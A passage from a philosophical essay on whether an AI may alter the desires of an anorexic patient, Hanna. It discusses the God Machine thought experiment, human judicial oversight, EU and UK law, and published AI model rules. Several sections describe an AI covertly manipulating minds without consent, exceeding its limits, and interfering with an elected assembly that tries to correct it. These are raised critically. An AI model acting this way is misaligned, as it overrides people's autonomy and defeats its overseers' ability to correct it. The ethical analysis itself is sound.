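However, treating the brain needn't bypass reasoning. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) want scientists to look for biomedical ways to improve people's moral motivation. They define an increase in the capacity for sympathy as becoming able to feel more sympathy in response to reasons for it, so a drug that clouded someone's awareness of suffering wouldn't qualify. An AI might similarly strengthen Hanna's response to the thought of dying, which she can describe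 but which barely moves her, so that the facts would persuade her. But the AI would have decided how strongly those facts affected her. With enough fear of death, almost anyone would abandon almost any value, so someone would have to decide how much fear is healthy.

The bioethicist Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, prefers methods that don't aim at any particular moral attitude. He argues that the only reliable ways to make people more moral are education, socialisation, parental supervision and techniques that improve thinking in general. For Hanna, the nearest equivalent is food, which would help her think about everything and would favour a particular conclusion less directly than adjusting her fear would.

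### Whether she would reject how the desire arose

The philosopher John Christman proposed judging a desire by its history. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), he argued that a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she didn't resist its development while paying attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted had she paid attention. Her reflection on that development must be minimally rational, free of self-deception, and unimpeded.

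Hanna's desire to be thin would fail the test if she looked back at her loneliness at 15 and objected to how it had shaped her. It would pass if she reacted as Lucy might and found in that history another reason to keep the desire, unless starvation or illness had inhibited her reflection. The indifference to thinness that the AI would give her fails more clearly, because she knows how it would arise and is resisting it.

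Christman later revised the test in *The Politics of Persons* (2009), asking whether a person would feel alienated from a trait if she reflected on how she had acquired it. This version protects Hanna less, because after treatment she could read a full record of what the AI had done and feel no alienation. Christman also requires that nothing distort her reflection, and he could argue that the treatment had distorted it. But her doctors would then need to say how she would have reflected without the distortion, which is what they were trying to find out.

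The original version therefore protects Hanna more before anyone treats her. But it can also protect a desire that an illness produced, if she reflects well enough to meet Christman's conditions and still wants to keep the desire.

### The God Machine

Persson and Savulescu have also imagined an AI, the God Machine, that changes people's minds without persuading them or asking their consent. It monitors everyone's mental states and can alter them within nanoseconds, without anyone noticing. It intervenes only when someone is about to commit, or has just decided to commit, a grave wrong such as murder, torture or rape. The person then changes their mind or forgets the plan. The machine ignores petty theft, because Persson and Savulescu regard its interference as bad in itself and justified only when it prevents something worse. They doubt that anyone will ever build it, but they want to know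 whether people have good reason to dislike the idea.

They don't count the machine as moral enhancement, because it doesn't improve a would-be murderer's motives. Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry*, a reply to their original article on the machine, doubts whether even drugs that improve people's behaviour count as moral enhancement. He argues that calling them that presupposes a contested account of what it is to act morally, and implies that alcohol can also make people more moral. Calling a change in Hanna "treatment" likewise presupposes an account of health.

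Persson and Savulescu argue that the machine would take little from people who never plan a serious crime. Someone who decides to stay in a room stays freely, they say, even if the door is locked without his knowledge. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, replies that people can lose something valuable without noticing. He thinks officials who secretly cancelled your passport would harm you even if you never tried to travel. He also describes seriously ill people who keep a lethal dose of painkillers in case they need it. If the machine secretly replaced the painkillers with sugar pills, Harris thinks these people would suffer a loss even if they died without trying to use them.

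He seems right about them, because being able to decide when to die mattered to them while they were alive. Their case is closer to Hanna's than the murderer's is. If an AI secretly removed her desire to be thin, it would take away a choice she cares about, even if she never missed it.

The main defence of the God Machine also doesn't apply to Hanna, because it depends on protecting victims. Persson and Savulescu would permanently forbid killing and torturing "innocent and non-consenting people", whereas Hanna endangers herself. Her family would suffer terribly if she died, but Persson and Savulescu don't argue that preventing such suffering would justify controlling someone's mind.

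Pugh's distinction between freedom of action and freedom of choice helps separate feeding Hanna from changing what she wants. In Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*, doctors condition Alex, a violent young man, to feel so sick when he intends to hurt someone that he can't do it. Pugh says this restricts what Alex can do but leaves him able to choose violence. He contrasts it with a hypothetical treatment that changes Alex's motives so that he never decides to be violent. Tube feeding is more like the treatment in the novel, since Hanna can still decide to refuse food and can complain to a judge. Removing her desire is more like Pugh's hypothetical treatment, since she would no longer want to complain.

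Harris also doubts that anyone could keep such a machine within its limits. It would have to think for itself, and it might conclude that people sin because of what they see, and so make all future children blind. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review the machine regularly. But they would permanently forbid some acts and permanently allow others, and the machine would interfere with the assembly's decision if members were about to change those lists. The assembly could therefore correct the machine only where the machine did not interfere.

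### A human decision-maker who is independent of the AI

To avoid this, Hanna's doctors could give the final decision to someone the AI doesn't control, such as a judge who hears from Hanna's lawyer and from a psychiatrist who isn't treating her. If the AI selected all the evidence, it could largely determine the verdict, so the judge would have to do more than sign a form. The judge could be somewhat more independent by talking to Hanna and writing down a provisional decision before reading the AI's prediction. The judge would also need the power to stop the treatment once it had begun.

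This doesn't answer the objection about Hanna's wishes, because the judge could rely only on the same earlier refusal and predicted gratitude. In 1965, many judges would have approved of making the gay man heterosexual. Physicians in Takimoto's survey disagreed with each other, which suggests that the outcome might also depend on which psychiatrist the judge heard from.

A judge still provides checks that the AI can't provide for itself. Hanna could appeal the decision, and the judge would have to explain it publicly and take responsibility for it. Judges also make different mistakes from one another, whereas an AI that every hospital used might repeat the same mistake with thousands of patients. But judges are slow and some will reject correct advice, so if the AI is very good, patients will die as a result. Under Yudkowsky's safety rule, that would be a reason to test the AI's predictions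 against human ones and keep the judge until the AI had done better.

### What the law allows

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since February 2025. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The Act doesn't mention changing a patient's values.

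In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) examined an earlier draft of the Act, which exempted AI systems with an approved therapeutic purpose from the ban on subliminal techniques if the patient gave specific informed consent. They accepted that persuasion can be essential to psychiatric treatment, but feared that companies could escape the ban by claiming a therapeutic purpose in their terms of service. They recommended licensing AI therapies. They also wanted the ban to cover changes in preferences, because a system might alter what someone wants long before that person acts on it.

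The final Act still refers to behaviour and has no therapeutic exemption in Article 5. According to recital 29, part of the preamble that helps courts interpret the law, the ban should not affect lawful medical practices such as psychological treatment of a mental disease. These practices must meet the applicable legal and medical standards, such as explicit consent by the patient or her legal representative. Hanna's doctors would therefore have to look to national medical law, where a representative might be able to consent for her. They could also argue that removing her desire prevents harm, so Article 5 doesn't apply at all.

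The Mental Health Act 2025, which the government is bringing into force in stages, introduces advance choice documents in England and Wales. A person with capacity can use one to record what she would want if she later became ill and doctors detained her. Health authorities have to tell people about these documents and help them write one. Clinicians have to consider the document, but it doesn't bind them as a self-binding directive is supposed to. If Hanna had written one at 19, her doctors would have had clearer evidence of her wishes than her sister's memory.

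UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. The recommendation, which is not legally binding, calls for informed consent and the protection of freedom of thought, and advises against using neurotechnology on children for non-therapeutic purposes. Its advice is clearer for Clara, who is 17 and healthy, than for Hanna, whose doctors would say their purpose is therapeutic.

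### What AI developers tell their models

Some companies have published rules about how their AI models should influence people. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its model Claude, users' reliance on Claude is acceptable if it is a kind they "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn how to write it. Claude is supposed to consider users' long-term wellbeing as well as their immediate requests.

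This resembles extrapolation, because Claude has to estimate what a person would approve of if she thought about it. But the constitution uses the estimate mainly to discourage Claude from making people dependent on it. The constitution also tells Claude to respect users' right to decide matters within their own lives, and to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument. So Claude may not manipulate Hanna into eating, even if it predicts that she would eventually thank it. OpenAI's Model Spec, a similar document, forbids OpenAI's models to steer users in pursuit of the models' own agenda, and counts psychological manipulation and hiding relevant facts as steering.

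These rules are for conversation, not for a machine that could edit desires. Claude could still face a version of Hanna's case in conversation. Suppose she asks it to plan a week of meals at 400 calories a day and says, truthfully, that she has reflected on this for years. If Claude relied only on her reflection, it might have to help. But the constitution also directs Claude to draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom about how to be good for someone, and it treats enabling unhealthy patterns as harmful. Claude would therefore have good grounds to refuse, based on what people in general know about starvation rather than on anything Hanna has said she wants.
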